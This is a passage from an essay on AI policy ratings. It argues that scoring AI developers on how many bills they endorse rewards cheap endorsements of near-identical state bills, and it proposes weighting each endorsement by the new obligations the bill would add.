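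If AI developers respond in the same way, they will make the easiest improvements first. They might publish a system prompt or sign a voluntary code without changing their lobbying. A similar study of AI policy would be difficult because the index covers only nine companies and nobody collects independent data on what they ask legislators for. A researcher could still compare companies that recently joined the index, such as Mistral, with similar ones outside it, such as Cohere, and see whose positions on new bills changed. With so few companies, only a very large effect would be detectable.

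Ratings can also change behaviour for the worse. In the 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published heart surgery death rates for individual hospitals and surgeons. David Dranove and colleagues found in *Is More Information Better?* (2003) that surgeons then operated on healthier patients, and that sicker patients did worse. The rates were adjusted for patients' health, but doctors knew more about their patients than the adjustment captured. AI developers likewise know more than raters about what a bill would cost them.

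### How a score invites cheap endorsements

A rater who awards points for each endorsement gives companies a reason to look for ones that commit them to little. A developer could back a law that requires what it already does, endorse a bill only after it has passed, or praise a proposal that has no text yet. Three rival chief executives endorsed Dario Amodei's September essay on slowing AI development: Altman, Musk and, as International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* reported, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis.

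The article contrasts this agreement with the products that the companies launched in early October, such as Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. This is a little unfair, since a small, cheap model does not speed up frontier development. A better test would be whether Google DeepMind and xAI have let outside evaluators in, as Amodei asked.

Nearly identical state bills make the problem worse. Bills in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee, like SB 53, would require developers to publish safety plans. A developer that already publishes one for California could endorse all three by writing three letters. If it had opposed one strict bill (−2) and endorsed SB 53 (+2), its average would be 0. The three new endorsements would raise that to +1.2, although the developer had accepted almost no new duties and hadn't changed its mind about the strict bill.

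A rater can prevent this by scoring each endorsement on how much the bill would add to the company's existing duties. Endorsing the Utah copy would then earn close to nothing, while endorsing Illinois's audit requirement before the vote would still earn full marks. Opposition to a strict bill would also stay on a company's record, even if it later supported many mild ones. Raters would need to know each company's existing obligations, which is more work than counting endorsements, but most are easy to look up in the three state laws now in force or on the way.

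This rule gives companies that care about their scores no reason to write endorsements that require little sacrifice. Such an endorsement may still help a legislator in Tennessee persuade colleagues that the industry can live with a bill.
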